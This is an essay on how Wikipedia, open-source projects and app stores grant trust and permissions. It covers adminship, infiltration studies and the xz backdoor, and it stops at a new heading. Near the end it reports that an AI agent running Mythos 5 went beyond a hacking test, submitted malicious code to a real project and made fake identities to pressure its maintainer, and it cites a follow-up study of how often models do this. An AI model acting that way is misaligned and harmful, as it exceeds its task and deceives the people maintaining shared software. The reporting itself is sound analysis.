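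Hill and Shaw (2020), in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, measured how much work a site loses when it imposes even a low barrier on everyone. They studied 136 wikis, mostly about games, television and other hobbies, that had let anyone edit and then suddenly required an account. They compared each wiki's activity in the eight weeks before and after the change, allowing for existing trends. The table shows their estimates for a typical wiki.

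| Weekly measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts contributing for the first time | 6.6 | 8.1 | +22% |
| Edits that someone later reverted | 44 | 10 | −77% |
| Edits that nobody reverted | 617 | 409 | −34% |

The requirement worked well against bad edits, but for each bad edit it prevented, the wiki lost about six edits that nobody would have reverted. Some of those six may have been worth little, since an edit can survive because nobody looked at it. Hill and Shaw therefore measured how much text lasted through later revisions, and this fell by 44%. People who already had accounts also made about 37% fewer unreverted edits, although the rule required nothing new of them. Hill and Shaw's explanation is that edits by outsiders prompt regular contributors to respond.

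The results varied widely, and unreverted edits rose on 50 of the wikis. Administrators had asked for the change or agreed to it, so the wikis studied may have had worse problems than most, which makes it risky to apply the figures directly to Wikipedia. But creating an account takes only a minute or two, so a rule that requires ten edits and four days would presumably turn away a larger share of the people who encounter it.

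Wikipedia protects few of its pages, but it bars new accounts from creating articles anywhere on the site. It made this rule permanent after the 2017 trial. Newcomers can still submit a draft for an experienced editor to review, so a determined newcomer can still get an article published, though it takes longer and they have less independence.

Bri noted that, according to a clerk for the Arbitration Committee, a newcomer breaks the rule on the Israel-Palestine conflict even by creating a draft on the topic. Newcomers can only request edits on a discussion page. In an October 2023 discussion in Wikipedia's *Arbitration/Requests/Clarification and Amendment/Archive 125*, one editor argued that this does little harm, because most well-meaning newcomers would only be requesting edits anyway. That may be true of people correcting a date, but the rule also stops a historian who has never edited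 Wikipedia from rewriting a poor article.

### Effort and intent

The main argument for automatic thresholds is that they save reviewers' time. If Wikipedia's 861 administrators had spent ten minutes reviewing each of its 2.38 million autoconfirmed accounts, they would have needed almost 400,000 hours, or about 460 hours each. No volunteer body could do that for a permission as minor as editing semi-protected pages. The argument is much weaker for extended confirmed status. Reviewing all 70,000 accounts with that status would have taken each administrator about 14 hours, spread over several years. Administrators could probably review some accounts at that tier, at least those that reached 500 edits suspiciously fast.

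Thresholds are also predictable and free of favouritism. A newcomer knows what to do and does not need to impress anyone. Impartiality matters most on subjects such as the Israel-Palestine conflict, where each camp accuses the other of bending the rules and would suspect any administrator who chose which newcomers to admit. Software that counts to 500 treats both camps alike, although it gives an advantage to people with spare time and to organised groups that can coach their members to reach the threshold.

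The drawback of counting activity is that people with bad intentions can also work hard. Administrators indefinitely barred one editor from the Israel-Palestine topic who had made more than 54,000 edits, according to JNS's *Wikipedia bans anti-Israel editor from editing articles on Israeli-Palestinian conflict*. That is over 100 times the requirement for extended confirmed status, so no threshold that ordinary volunteers could meet would have kept this person out.

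A platform can sometimes review newcomers' contributions instead of relying on the count. Under Wikipedia's pending changes protection, anyone can edit a page, but readers who are not logged in see a newcomer's edit only after a reviewer has approved it. This leaves vandals with little to gain while only delaying honest newcomers' edits. However, reviewers have to read every such edit, so the method works better on pages that are edited less often. It also cannot replace a threshold for actions that take effect immediately, such as sending private messages.

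## Permissions granted by community judgment: Wikipedia administrators

To become an administrator on the English Wikipedia, an editor formally needs only extended confirmed status, but also has to persuade other editors, who read the candidate's record and vote. They can notice problems that an edit count doesn't show, such as trivial work or a habit of misrepresenting sources. But reading takes volunteers' time, and a candidate who knows what voters like can prepare.

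### A request for adminship, step by step

From 2003 to 2024 the only way to become an administrator was a "request for adminship", and candidates can still choose it. Wikipedia's page for these requests warns that the discussion can be intense and advises would-be candidates to study past requests, consult editors they respect or hold an informal poll first.

Editors can nominate themselves or accept someone else's nomination. The candidate then posts a statement on a special page, with evidence from past contributions, and other editors have a week to search the candidate's history, ask questions and comment. Anyone with extended confirmed status can vote for or against, publicly under their own account name. Discussion and voting happen at the same time, so a discovery on the fifth day can still change the result.

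At the end of the week the decision passes to the bureaucrats, a small group of editors the community has chosen through a stricter version of the same process. They judge whether there is a consensus and discuss close cases among themselves. They are meant to weigh arguments as well as votes, but *Manipulation among the arbiters of collective intelligence* (Das, Lavoie and Magdon-Ismail, 2016), which covers the site's history up to February 2012, found that the vote share settled almost every case, with an effective pass mark of 69% support.

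A successful candidate receives all of an administrator's powers at once. Das and colleagues note that new administrators receive little further oversight unless they blatantly break policy.

### What voters reward

In 2008, Burke and Kraut published a statistical model that uses a candidate's past activity, but not the votes, to predict whether a request for adminship will succeed. Das and colleagues fitted a version of it to data from a longer period. For a random pair of one successful and one unsuccessful candidate, their version ranked the successful one higher 82% of the time. The table shows how the predicted chance of success changed when one measure rose by a standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between candidates) and the others stayed at their averages.

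| Measure | Increase | Change in chance of success, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Articles edited | 4,060 | +7.4 |
| Edits to the noticeboard for administrators' attention | 343 | +7.1 |
| Share of edits with a written summary | 20 percentage points | +6.6 |
| Time since first edit | 13 months | +4.1 |
| Edits to the page for reporting vandals | 171 | −2.0 |
| Edits to users' discussion pages | 3,071 | −5.2 |
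| Date of the request | 18 months later | −11.2 |

These are associations, so a candidate who copied the pattern would not necessarily gain as much. Still, briefly explaining each edit was associated with almost as large an increase in the chance of becoming an administrator as editing 4,060 more articles, and it is far less work. Someone who wanted adminship for a hidden purpose could easily adopt the habit. Reporting vandals, one of the duties administrators need help with, was associated with a slightly lower chance. This may be because it makes enemies, in which case candidates have an incentive to avoid it.

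### Fewer candidates, and elections by secret ballot

The last row of the table reflects how much harder requests for adminship became to pass. Fewer people now make them. Requests fell from 920 in 2007 to 36 in 2016 and have since averaged about 23 a year, according to Wikipedia's administrator elections page. The site had about 1,000 administrators in 2006 and 861 in April 2024. That October, The Signpost (2024) still described their number as declining.

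Many editors blamed the public ordeal, and in October 2024 they tried administrator elections as an alternative. Candidates answer questions for several days, then voters decide by secret ballot over a week. Candidates don't compete for a fixed number of places. Each needs 70% support and at least 20 votes in favour, although administrators seeking to keep the role after a recall petition need only 55% support. Three editors with CheckUser access look for duplicate votes and sockpuppets, using network addresses and browser details that the voting software deletes after 60 days.

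The trial drew 35 candidates, more than the previous known record of 28 simultaneous candidacies in December 2005. Editors then voted to hold an election about every five months. These are the results of the first three.

| Election | Candidates | Withdrew | Elected | Share of remaining candidates elected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 35 | 3 | 11 | 34% |
| July 2025 | 17 | 1 | 9 | 56% |
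| December 2025 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 75% |

The three elections produced 26 administrators in 14 months, more than had typically applied in a year. But the number of candidates halved each time, which suggests that the trial drew on a backlog of people who had been putting off a request. Elections may also have drawn candidates away from the older route. The Signpost's *News and notes* (2025) reported that a successful request in autumn 2025 was the first since April. A fourth election was scheduled for May 2026.

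A secret ballot spares candidates a week of public opposition and lets voters oppose a future administrator without fear of retaliation. But it also gives voters less information, because they no longer have to give reasons that others can check. Discussion closes before voting starts, so information discovered late is less likely to reach every voter.

Editors are still adjusting how much protection candidates get. Monitors could originally remove personal attacks from the discussion, but in one election they also removed questions they considered inappropriate. In August 2026, Czarking0 and colleagues reported a consensus that monitors may deal with "blatantly inappropriate" questions. This gives monitors some influence over what voters learn. Monitors cannot nominate candidates or publicly take sides, though they can vote.

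### The CAMERA emails and Wifione

In April 2008 Electronic Intifada, a pro-Palestinian publication, released messages from a campaign by CAMERA, a pro-Israel media-monitoring group. The messages asked volunteers to keep Wikipedia articles about Israel from "becoming tainted by anti-Israel editors". They also explained how volunteers could become administrators. Volunteers would first edit the way voters expect candidates to, then use their status as administrators to influence disputes about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

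Gilead Ini, who started the campaign, defended it as "a good-faith effort to ensure accuracy". *Pushing Your Point of View* (2011), an earlier study by Das, Lavoie and Magdon-Ismail, quotes his defence to show how hard it is to prove bad faith when people sincerely believe what they are promoting. The emails are evidence that people planned to seek promotion and then abuse the role. Neither study identifies an administrator who gained the role this way.

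An editor called Wifione became an administrator and then promoted a private interest. After joining in 2009, Wifione heavily edited articles about the Indian Institute of Planning and Management, an unaccredited business school, but did far less of this editing shortly before requesting adminship. Voters knew about the earlier editing but seem to have concluded that Wifione had changed for good.

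Wifione avoided the subject for about eight months after promotion, then resumed editing articles about the institute and its competitors. The Arbitration Committee banned the account in February 2015 after allegations that Wifione had promoted the institute and denigrated its rivals for commercial reasons.

Here the relevant evidence was available before the vote, but voters gave more weight to the recent improvement. This is reasonable for most people, since a community that never forgave early mistakes would lose many good editors. But improvement just before a vote is weak evidence of reform, because a candidate who planned to return to the subject afterward would also have reason to stop before the vote.

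### Measuring what administrators do after promotion

Das and colleagues studied how often administrators narrow their focus to a contentious subject once they have the role. Administrators are supposed to deal with disputes and vandals, so an increase in their editing of controversial pages would be weak evidence by itself. The researchers therefore designed a score that is high only when someone concentrates on controversial pages about related subjects.

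The researchers first estimated how controversial each page was. Editors sometimes label an article as controversial, so the researchers trained a model to predict how many versions of a page would carry the label, using features such as its length and how often people had undone one another's changes. They divided the results by the highest value to give every page a controversy level c between 0 and 1. If p is the share of a user's edits made on a page, the user's simple controversy score is the sum of p × c over all the pages they edited.

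The "clustered controversy score" multiplies each term in this sum by a third number, which measures how closely the page fits with the user's other controversial work. To calculate this number for a page, the researchers averaged the similarity between pairs of pages the user had edited, giving a pair more weight if the user had edited its pages heavily, if they were controversial and if they resembled the page in question. A program measured similarity by sorting the encyclopedia's vocabulary into 1,000 topics and comparing each page's mix of topics.

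The 2011 study illustrates the difference with two editors who have each made 100 edits, including 25 to the article on the US Republican Party. The first made the remaining 75 to pages about Republican politicians and bills, some of them uncontroversial. The second made them to articles on the IRA, the Catholic Church and Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales. The second editor has the higher simple score, but the first would stand out on the clustered score.

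The researchers tested the score on 2,249 active users whom administrators had blocked for offences such as edit warring or using sockpuppets. In 68% of random pairs of one blocked user and one never-blocked user, the blocked user had the higher score, compared with 50% expected by chance. That is useful for comparing large groups but far too weak for accusing an individual. The simple controversy score did almost as well, so this test does not show that the clustering adds anything.

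In a second test, Das and colleagues looked for phrases typical of one party's speeches in the US Congress. Among administrators in the top fifth by clustered score, 46 of 283 had added such a phrase in a sample of 50 edits each, compared with 27 of 283 in the bottom fifth. They took this as evidence of manipulation, but they did not limit the sample to political articles, so some of the difference could arise because high scorers edit political articles more often.

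### More sharp changes than chance predicts

For the main comparison, Das and colleagues calculated each successful and unsuccessful applicant's clustered score for the 180 days before and the 180 days after their request for adminship. For editors who had never applied, they used the 180 days on either side of a randomly chosen edit.

Editors who had never applied became slightly less focused on controversial subjects, with their scores falling by about 2% to 4% on average, while new administrators' scores rose by about 5% to 15%. The researchers also counted the new administrators whose scores rose by more than those of 95% of the editors who had never applied. They found 119, compared with the 67.5 or so expected if administrators had changed in the same way as those editors.

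The calculation implies about 1,350 administrators, so the 119 flagged are just under 9% of them. Random variation would rarely push the count above about 85, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the excess over the expected 67 or 68 is only about 52 people, or 4% of all administrators. If 67 or 68 of those flagged would have changed this much anyway, more than half of them did nothing unusual for an active editor, and there is no way to tell from the score which ones.

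The result also depends on how the researchers measured controversy. When they used a scale that rated many fairly controversial pages almost as high as the most bitterly disputed ones, the result disappeared, and fewer administrators than expected showed large changes. The result held when they changed how they judged similarity or weighted the signs of controversy, and one version found 146 administrators above the threshold.

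The 2011 study used this kind of scale and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that administrators' behaviour was more stable than other prolific editors' and that the adminship process "works well". The researchers had changed their view by the 2013 conference version.

Their explanation for the discrepancy is plausible. The administrators of interest moved from moderately controversial subjects to the most contentious ones, such as abortion and homeopathy, and a scale that compresses the top hides such a move. An infiltrator would also want to make this kind of move. But a finding that reverses when researchers choose another reasonable scale deserves less confidence than the gap between 119 and 67.5 suggests.

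### Which votes gave a warning

Das and colleagues also asked whether voters could have predicted who would change. Neither a candidate's past activity, as scored by the Burke and Kraut model, nor the share of votes in favour helped to predict this. Candidates who did better on these two measures tended to change slightly more, but the tendency was not statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that popular candidates are riskier.

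A third measure did separate the groups. It weights voters using a method that Ghosh, Kale and McAfee designed for filtering spam. The method starts from a table with a row for each request and a column for each voter, containing 1 for support, −1 for opposition and 0 for no vote. It then finds the pattern of results that best accounts for who agreed with whom across all the requests. Voters who usually fit this pattern count for more, and those who vote erratically count for less.

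Suppose two candidates each have 80% support. Most of the first candidate's opponents usually vote with the eventual consensus, while the second candidate's opponents object to almost everyone. The candidates tie on a plain count, but the second has the higher weighted score.

Among the 708 administrators with lower weighted scores, the clustered controversy score rose by about 14% to 31% on average after promotion. The 642 with higher weighted scores showed no significant rise. They edited more controversial pages than before, as administrators should, but spread this work across subjects. The two groups had behaved alike before their requests, so the weighted votes seem to have reflected something that the researchers' measures of activity missed.

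Das and colleagues believe that the more reliable voters read the candidates' contributions. If true, this would be a strong argument for human judgment, but the researchers did not observe how anyone reached a decision. They also measured reliability by agreement with other voters, and nobody checked whether the candidates a voter had supported went on to behave well.

If Wikipedia adopted weighted voting, a group of attackers could build up their weights by voting with the majority on easy cases, then use them to support their own candidate. The study's calculation also used votes cast after each request, though the researchers note that a live version could use only earlier votes.

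Administrator elections make the method harder to use because election staff see the list of ballots after the vote only in random order and without names, so they cannot weight a ballot by the voter's record. The elections made standing for adminship less unpleasant, but they also removed the data needed for the only warning sign that worked in this study.

### Infiltration, good-faith work or the effect of power

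An administrator who suddenly concentrates on a topic such as abortion or homeopathy might be an infiltrator who hid that interest until they were promoted. They might also be trying to calm a dispute that other editors find exhausting. Or they might have had no such plan and changed their behavior because of the promotion itself, for instance because other editors now give way more easily in arguments.

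At least some of the changes appear to have been made in good faith. In the 2011 study, researchers looked closely at two of the ten administrators whose clustered scores had risen most. One had moved from mathematics to conspiracy theories about the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the other from a mixture of subjects, including rechargeable batteries, to the civil war in Sri Lanka. Both were mediating and enforcing neutrality, and did not appear to be breaking policy.

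However, this kind of inspection can miss subtle bias. An administrator could remove every slanted edit from one side of a dispute and ignore those from the other. Each removal would be correct, so the favouritism would show only in the overall pattern.

Das and colleagues compared successful and unsuccessful candidates with similar weighted scores to separate the effect of promotion from the character of the people who seek it. Only the successful candidates became more focused on controversial subjects. Many of the unsuccessful ones became less focused on them, like editors who had never applied. This makes it unlikely that ambitious editors drift towards controversy whether or not they are promoted.

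But all three explanations predict this result. An infiltrator who failed to become an administrator might keep up the act to try again. A willing mediator who failed would have fewer tools for settling disputes. And if power changes people, it would not have changed candidates who never received it.

The matching is also incomplete. The bureaucrats' decisions followed the plain vote share, so two candidates with the same weighted score but different results had usually received different shares of the vote. Other voters may have noticed something about the candidates that also affected their later behaviour. Promoting some candidates at random would remove this problem, but no community would accept it. Comparing candidates who finished just above and just below 69% would come closer to a random experiment, since small accidents decide many such results, but at about 23 requests a year,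 collecting enough close cases would take a long time.

The 180-day window also misses infiltrators who wait longer than that. Wifione waited about eight months before returning to the business school, so the return itself came too late for the main comparison. The number of infiltrators could therefore be higher than the excess of about 52 people, or lower, because the excess includes honest mediators.

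The score may be more useful for deciding whose work to read, as Das and colleagues proposed in 2011, than for estimating how common infiltration is. In the later study, volunteers could have managed this by examining the edits of 119 administrators over several years. To catch someone like Wifione, they would need to repeat the check well after the first six months and compare the new edits with the candidate's earliest ones, made before the improvement that won the vote.

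## Commit access in open-source projects and the xz backdoor

Open-source projects judge candidates on their code, which people can test, much as Wikipedia's voters judge candidates on their edits. Other Wikipedia editors can undo most of what a bad administrator does, but the damage is harder to undo when someone misuses an open-source project's most powerful permission, which is publishing releases. That person can put software on other people's computers, and the project can't remove it.

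### From a first patch to publishing releases

A newcomer starts by sending a patch, a proposed change to the code. On GitHub, contributors send patches as "pull requests", while some older projects use email. Someone with more power must then accept, or "merge", the change. A contributor's standing matters at this stage, well before any formal promotion. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, note that the decision to merge depends partly on the contributor's reputation and earlier dealings with the project.

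Commit access is permission to change a project's code directly, without someone else merging the change. Committers usually merge other people's patches too, so they decide which strangers' work is accepted. Projects can limit this power. Apache Arrow, a data-processing project, gives new committers write access to the code but no administrative access. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, announced eight new maintainers in *Welcoming Ghostty Subsystem Maintainers*, each responsible for part of the program.

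Publishing a release is a separate step from committing code. A maintainer packages the code as it stands on a certain day, gives it a version number and announces it. Most Linux users get these packages through a distribution such as Debian or Fedora, which combines thousands of programs into a complete operating system and passes on new versions. A committer's bad change is in public view before it is released, so other developers have a chance to spot it. The person who makes the release decides what goes out, and in a small project that is often the person who wrote the code.

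### A vote, an identity check or one person's decision

According to the Apache Software Foundation's *Adding committers*, any member of a project's management committee can nominate a contributor for commit access. The committee discusses the candidate frankly on a private mailing list, then holds a week-long vote. Approval requires at least three votes in favour and no vetoes, so one suspicious member can block it. Members consider how the candidate cooperates, takes criticism and helps with dull tasks. They should know the candidate's name, but nobody checks identity documents.

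The bar for commit access can be low. One project's guide on the Apache Software Foundation's wiki sets it at three or four decent patches. The foundation argues that inviting someone too early carries very little risk because the project can reverse any mistake in its code, whereas a good contributor who waits too long may leave permanently. It also says that setting the bar too high has killed many projects. This argument holds for commit access but not for releases, because reversing a change in the project's code does not repair a computer that has already run a malicious version.

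Debian, whose volunteer developers can upload software that reaches its users, requires more of applicants. They first contribute for a while, often by preparing packages that an existing developer checks. As Debian's *Applying to Become a Member* explains, a developer who has worked with the applicant must then support the application, and an application manager guides the applicant through the remaining checks. Separate account managers make the final decision.

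One of the checks concerns identity. Debian's *Applicant's Checklist* requires at least two official developers to have signed the applicant's cryptographic key, which lets others confirm that a message or upload comes from its holder. *Key Signing and The Identity Problem* (2005) explains that a signature at the time meant a developer had looked at a photo ID, compared it with the person's face and matched the name to the key. Debian's rules allow some use of pseudonyms, and they offer help to applicants who live too far from members to meet two easily.

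A photo ID doesn't reveal its holder's intentions, and a government could issue its spy a convincing one. But an impostor still has to send a real person to meet two members, who may remember the face. This takes more effort than opening another email account and makes it harder for one person to pose as several.

Most small projects have no committee or identity check. The founder notices who has been helping and gives that person access when it would save time. A maintainer who has worked with someone for a year may know more about their abilities than a committee would. But nobody else has to agree, and a maintainer who badly needs help has a strong reason to say yes.

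### How an attacker became an xz maintainer

The xz project makes file-compression software that many Linux systems use. Lasse Collin helped design its file format between 2005 and 2008 and was still maintaining the software, unpaid, when an attacker using the name Jia Tan began to help. In *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Cox (2024) used emails and the project's records to reconstruct what followed.

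| Date | Event | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2021 | Jia Tan sends a first, harmless patch | Contact with the project |
| 7 February 2022 | Collin merges a first change by Jia Tan | The start of a record |
| April to June 2022 | Little-known accounts complain about slow progress | Pressure on Collin to share control |
| 28 October 2022 | Jia Tan joins the project's GitHub organisation | No special access, but a necessary step towards it |
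| 30 November 2022 | Bug reports start going to both Collin and Jia Tan | Early warning of problems that users notice |
| 30 December 2022 | Jia Tan merges changes directly | Commit access, by this date at the latest |
| 18 March 2023 | Jia Tan publishes a first release | Control over what users receive |
| 24 February 2024 | Jia Tan publishes the first release with a backdoor | Potential secret access to computers running it |
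| 9 March 2024 | Jia Tan publishes a second one | A replacement for the first, which had caused errors |
| 29 March 2024 | Andres Freund, a software developer, reveals the backdoor publicly | |

The attacker gained commit access about 14 months after submitting a first patch, and misused it almost 14 months after that. A check like the one Das and colleagues ran on Wikipedia administrators, which covered the 180 days after promotion, would have ended months before the misuse began.

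In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) examined the project's code history, emails and GitHub activity. They found only eight malicious commits, all from 2024. The rest of Jia Tan's activity looked like ordinary maintenance.

### Why the attack got so far

Most of the attacker's work was useful. Jia Tan reviewed other people's code competently, answered users' questions and announced releases. Przymus and Durieux found that the main contribution, measured by lines changed, was to documentation and translations. Such dull work attracts little scrutiny, and Apache's guidance treats it as a sign of commitment. Given the number of languages involved, Przymus and Durieux suspect that the attacker saved effort by using automatic translation or copying text from other projects.

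A vote might therefore have gone in Jia Tan's favour. Collin had merged four of the attacker's patches by 22 April 2022, less than six months after the first one arrived, which would roughly have met the standard of three or four decent patches. Nothing in the record by then showed that Jia Tan was an attacker rather than a volunteer.

The complaints put more pressure on Collin to share the work. An account named Jigar Kumar wrote that "progress will not happen until there is new maintainer", and one named Dennis Ens suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. Cox considers it likely that these were sockpuppets. Many of the email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, and were never used on the mailing list again. Maintainers get similar messages from real users, so Collin had no easy way to tell whether the impatience was staged.

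The effect of the pressure is less clear. On 19 May 2022, the day Ens first wrote, Collin replied that Jia Tan had been helping privately and might get a bigger role. Only one complaint from Kumar had arrived by then, and the harshest messages came in June. The pressure may have hurried a promotion that Collin was already considering, rather than caused it.

Collin also had to decide alone. He told the list that he had long-term health problems and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". In a project with a committee, outside accounts could still have complained, but they would have had no vote, and a colleague with more time might have asked who they were. Refusing help would also have been risky, because an exhausted maintainer may be slow to fix accidental bugs that attackers can exploit.

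The last weakness was that xz release packages routinely contained files that were not in the project's public code, because maintainers generate them while preparing a release. The attacker altered one of these files. A volunteer who had read every change in the public code would still not have seen everything that users received, and neither would a required second reviewer unless they also checked the package. One remedy is a reproducible build, which lets other people rebuild a release from the public code and confirm that the results match. After the attack was discovered, the distribution Arch Linux switched to building xz directly from the public code.

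Debian's identity checks did not help, because they apply only to Debian's own members. Debian added the first backdoored release to its development version two days after it came out. Debian's package uploaders had been through its membership process or worked with someone who had, but the person who wrote the backdoored release only had to satisfy Collin.

### How luck exposed the backdoor

Freund, who works on the PostgreSQL database at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor by accident. According to Przymus and Durieux, he noticed that remote logins were using an unusual amount of processing power and kept investigating until he found the cause. He privately alerted Debian and other distributions on 28 March 2024 and published a warning the next day.

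By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, but not the stable versions that most servers run. Przymus and Durieux believe the attacker was aiming for the next version of Red Hat's Linux system, which many companies use and which was released on 30 April. They know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor.

Some users had already seen crashes on the day of the first release, and testing software began to report errors on 4 March. Jia Tan's position as a maintainer had made it possible to insert the backdoor, and it now helped to hide it. Jia Tan was responsible for fixing such problems, and published a plausible explanation along with a new version in which the errors were gone.

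The attacker may also have rushed. Developers of another program were removing its connection to xz for unrelated reasons, and their change would have defeated the attack. Cox mentions one commentator's speculation that the change led the attacker to act sooner than planned. With more time, the attacker might have produced a backdoor that did not slow logins.

Freund could trace the problem because the software was open to inspection, which is an advantage over products whose code is secret. But no routine check led him to it, which also makes it hard to estimate how often such attacks fail. Known cases leave out successful backdoors that nobody has noticed, so they give too high an estimate of p, the chance in the attacker's condition that someone stops the abuse.

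Collin then had to review almost three years of the attacker's contributions. GitHub had suspended Collin's account along with Jia Tan's and restored it on 2 April. The project has since gained a second maintainer, an established contributor to another Linux distribution, and was more active in 2025 than before Jia Tan arrived.

### The University of Minnesota's flawed patches

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether Linux reviewers would notice flaws introduced by people without commit access. They used false names to email small patches to developers of the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each patch was meant to fix a minor problem while introducing a new flaw. The researchers said they had taken care to stop any flawed patch from being merged. A security conference accepted their paper for 2021.

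In April 2021 the university's researchers sent another batch of patches, which kernel developers considered worthless. In response, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, banned contributions from the university, and Wu and Lu withdrew their paper. Volunteers then re-examined 435 earlier contributions from the university. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board reported in May that the great majority were sound, though 39 still needed fixing. It also reported that reviewers had rejected or ignored all the invalid patches sent under false names.

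This is encouraging evidence about review, although a handful of patches is a small sample and the kernel has far more reviewers than most projects. The Minnesota researchers had to get every flaw past somebody else, in code that anyone could read. Commit access removed that obstacle for Jia Tan, who could merge changes personally and then decide what went into the release.

The ban punished colleagues who had no part in the experiment, and it would not have prevented the experiment, since Wu and Lu had not used their university addresses. But the researchers had experimented on volunteers without their consent, and the volunteers had no quick way to tell which other contributions to trust. The board later asked the university to have experienced developers check its patches before sending them, which in effect put the whole institution on a new probation.

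### AI agents as contributors

Jia Tan spent more than two years building a record of contributions. Language models can now do much of the same work, including translations, documentation and small repairs, with far less effort. *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* (Neil, 2026), a complaint by an open-source maintainer, describes people who ask a model to find interesting projects, look for problems in them and submit fixes. They usually want to impress employers. An attacker could use the same method to look experienced and helpful in many projects at once.

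So far the most visible result has been a large number of poor contributions. Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular GitHub projects for pull requests whose titles or labels marked them as "AI slop", meaning low-quality AI-generated work. They found 1,786, sent by 1,074 accounts. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May and stayed near that level through July. Only 76 projects had any, and two of them received 42% of the total. The problem is probably more widespread, because many maintainers close such requests without labelling them.

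Low-quality AI contributions waste maintainers' time, but they are unlikely to earn anyone a promotion because maintainers rarely merge them. Competent AI work is a bigger problem for a system that promotes people based on their past contributions. De Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, estimates that about 80% of the pull requests to his project now involve AI, and finds that they have become much better over the past year, which benefits his users. But a series of good patches no longer shows that someone has spent months learning how a project works.

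Przymus and Durieux suggest crediting automated changes to the tool instead of the person who submitted them, so that people do not gain unearned credibility. This would depend on submitters being honest about their use of tools. In Raskin and colleagues' study, submitters disclosed their use of AI in only 14% of the pull requests.

An AI agent can also attack a project without a human planning it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave several of them a simulated hacking challenge. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one agent, running Anthropic's Mythos 5, went beyond the challenge and submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. The agent then created fake identities to press the maintainer to approve the code.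 The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The fake accounts served the same purpose as the ones that wrote to Collin. But the agent had no standing in the project and the whole episode took place within four days, so the maintainer had no record of helpful work to weigh against the suspicious code. An agent that first made useful contributions for several months would be harder to refuse, and software can easily take that long.

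The incident provides little evidence of how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. The task was hard, and AISI had set it up wrongly in some runs, which gave the agent reason to believe it could not be solved within the rules. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later ran eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while several other models did so rarely or never. Some of the newer models often recognised that they were being tested, so their better results may not carry over to real work.

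When Mythos 5 stopped short of an attack in these simulations, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as trouble opening an email or GitHub account. Small barriers to opening accounts may therefore stop some agents, at least until agents get better at bypassing them.

### Vouching systems and limits on newcomers

Maintainers have responded in 2026 by restricting what strangers can send. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) describes the new controls on GitHub. Since February, projects have been able to limit pull requests to existing collaborators or block them entirely. Since June, they have also been able to cap the number of pull requests an outsider can have open at once. In October, GitHub added automatic exemptions for accounts above a certain age or with enough merged work in the project.

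As with Wikipedia's automatic thresholds, an attacker can qualify for those exemptions by letting accounts age or getting a few simple patches merged. Raskin and colleagues found that the typical account had sent just one slop request, though one had sent 52. The limit itself would restrain the heaviest senders but do little about a thousand people who send one each.

Some projects ask people to vouch for newcomers instead. Hashimoto built a system for this called *Vouch*, which he uses for Ghostty. A project using it keeps a public list of people its collaborators trust. A collaborator can add someone with a short comment, or "denounce" a person to block them. The software can automatically close pull requests from anyone not on the list. Hashimoto argues that the effort of understanding a program used to keep out most poor contributions, and that AI has removed this filter.

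Being on the list only allows someone to contribute, so a mistaken vouch does limited harm. The risk grows when projects share their lists, which Vouch also allows. One careless maintainer could then admit an attacker to many projects, and one with a grudge could shut an honest person out of them. The Apache Software Foundation avoids this by having each project judge people for itself. By contrast, *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*, by a developer who goes by rosslazer, describes combining public lists into a score that gives more weight to vouches from popular projects. It also describes a plan to use the score to approve contributors automatically. Such a score would give people a reason to trade vouches, as some Stack Overflow users trade votes.

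There is little evidence yet on whether these limits work. Hashimoto has mentioned good feedback on Vouch but still calls it experimental. According to Pipeline Mag's *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026), an AI-generated article, GitHub has quoted a maintainer of the AI project AutoGPT who finds it easier to face a pull request when he knows that the sender hasn't just opened five or ten bad ones. This is one user's opinion, quoted by the company that built the feature. Nobody appears to have compared similar projects with and without these limits, or counted the good contributions that they turn away.

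Chiang mainly objects that the limits reduce the volume of poor work but don't establish who can be trusted. Jia Tan, the attacker, would have passed all of them. Jia Tan sent a modest number of sound patches, and Collin would gladly have vouched for their author.

A project can also screen contributions instead of contributors. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws in January 2026, after the share that proved genuine fell from over 15% to under 5%. But they still accept pull requests from anyone, Chiang reports, because no human has to review one until it has passed about 200 automated checks. These checks treat newcomers and veterans alike, but they are less effective against flaws designed to pass them.

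Limiting contributions from strangers might still make another xz backdoor less likely by giving maintainers time to think. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern in a Linux Foundation survey. Yet overworked maintainers also need successors, who have to start as strangers. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb (2026) says he used to prioritize new contributors, partly as an investment in the community, but now plans to focus on people who use the software. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) reports that other projects, including the drawing tool tldraw, refuse outside pull requests altogether and have their own AI agents write the changes. This policy prevents both attackers and potential successors from earning trust by sending patches.

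## Developer standing in app stores

Users of xz depended on one volunteer's judgement about who could publish releases. On a phone, a company usually makes that decision. Apple's App Store and Google Play both charge developers a fee, verify their identity, and review each app and update before release. They also record violations and can close a developer's account because of them.

The controls support one another. App review reveals little about the developer, but a verified identity makes it harder for someone who has been banned to return under another name. A developer's record lets the store punish repeated small violations more severely than a single mistake.

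### Fees, identity checks and twelve testers

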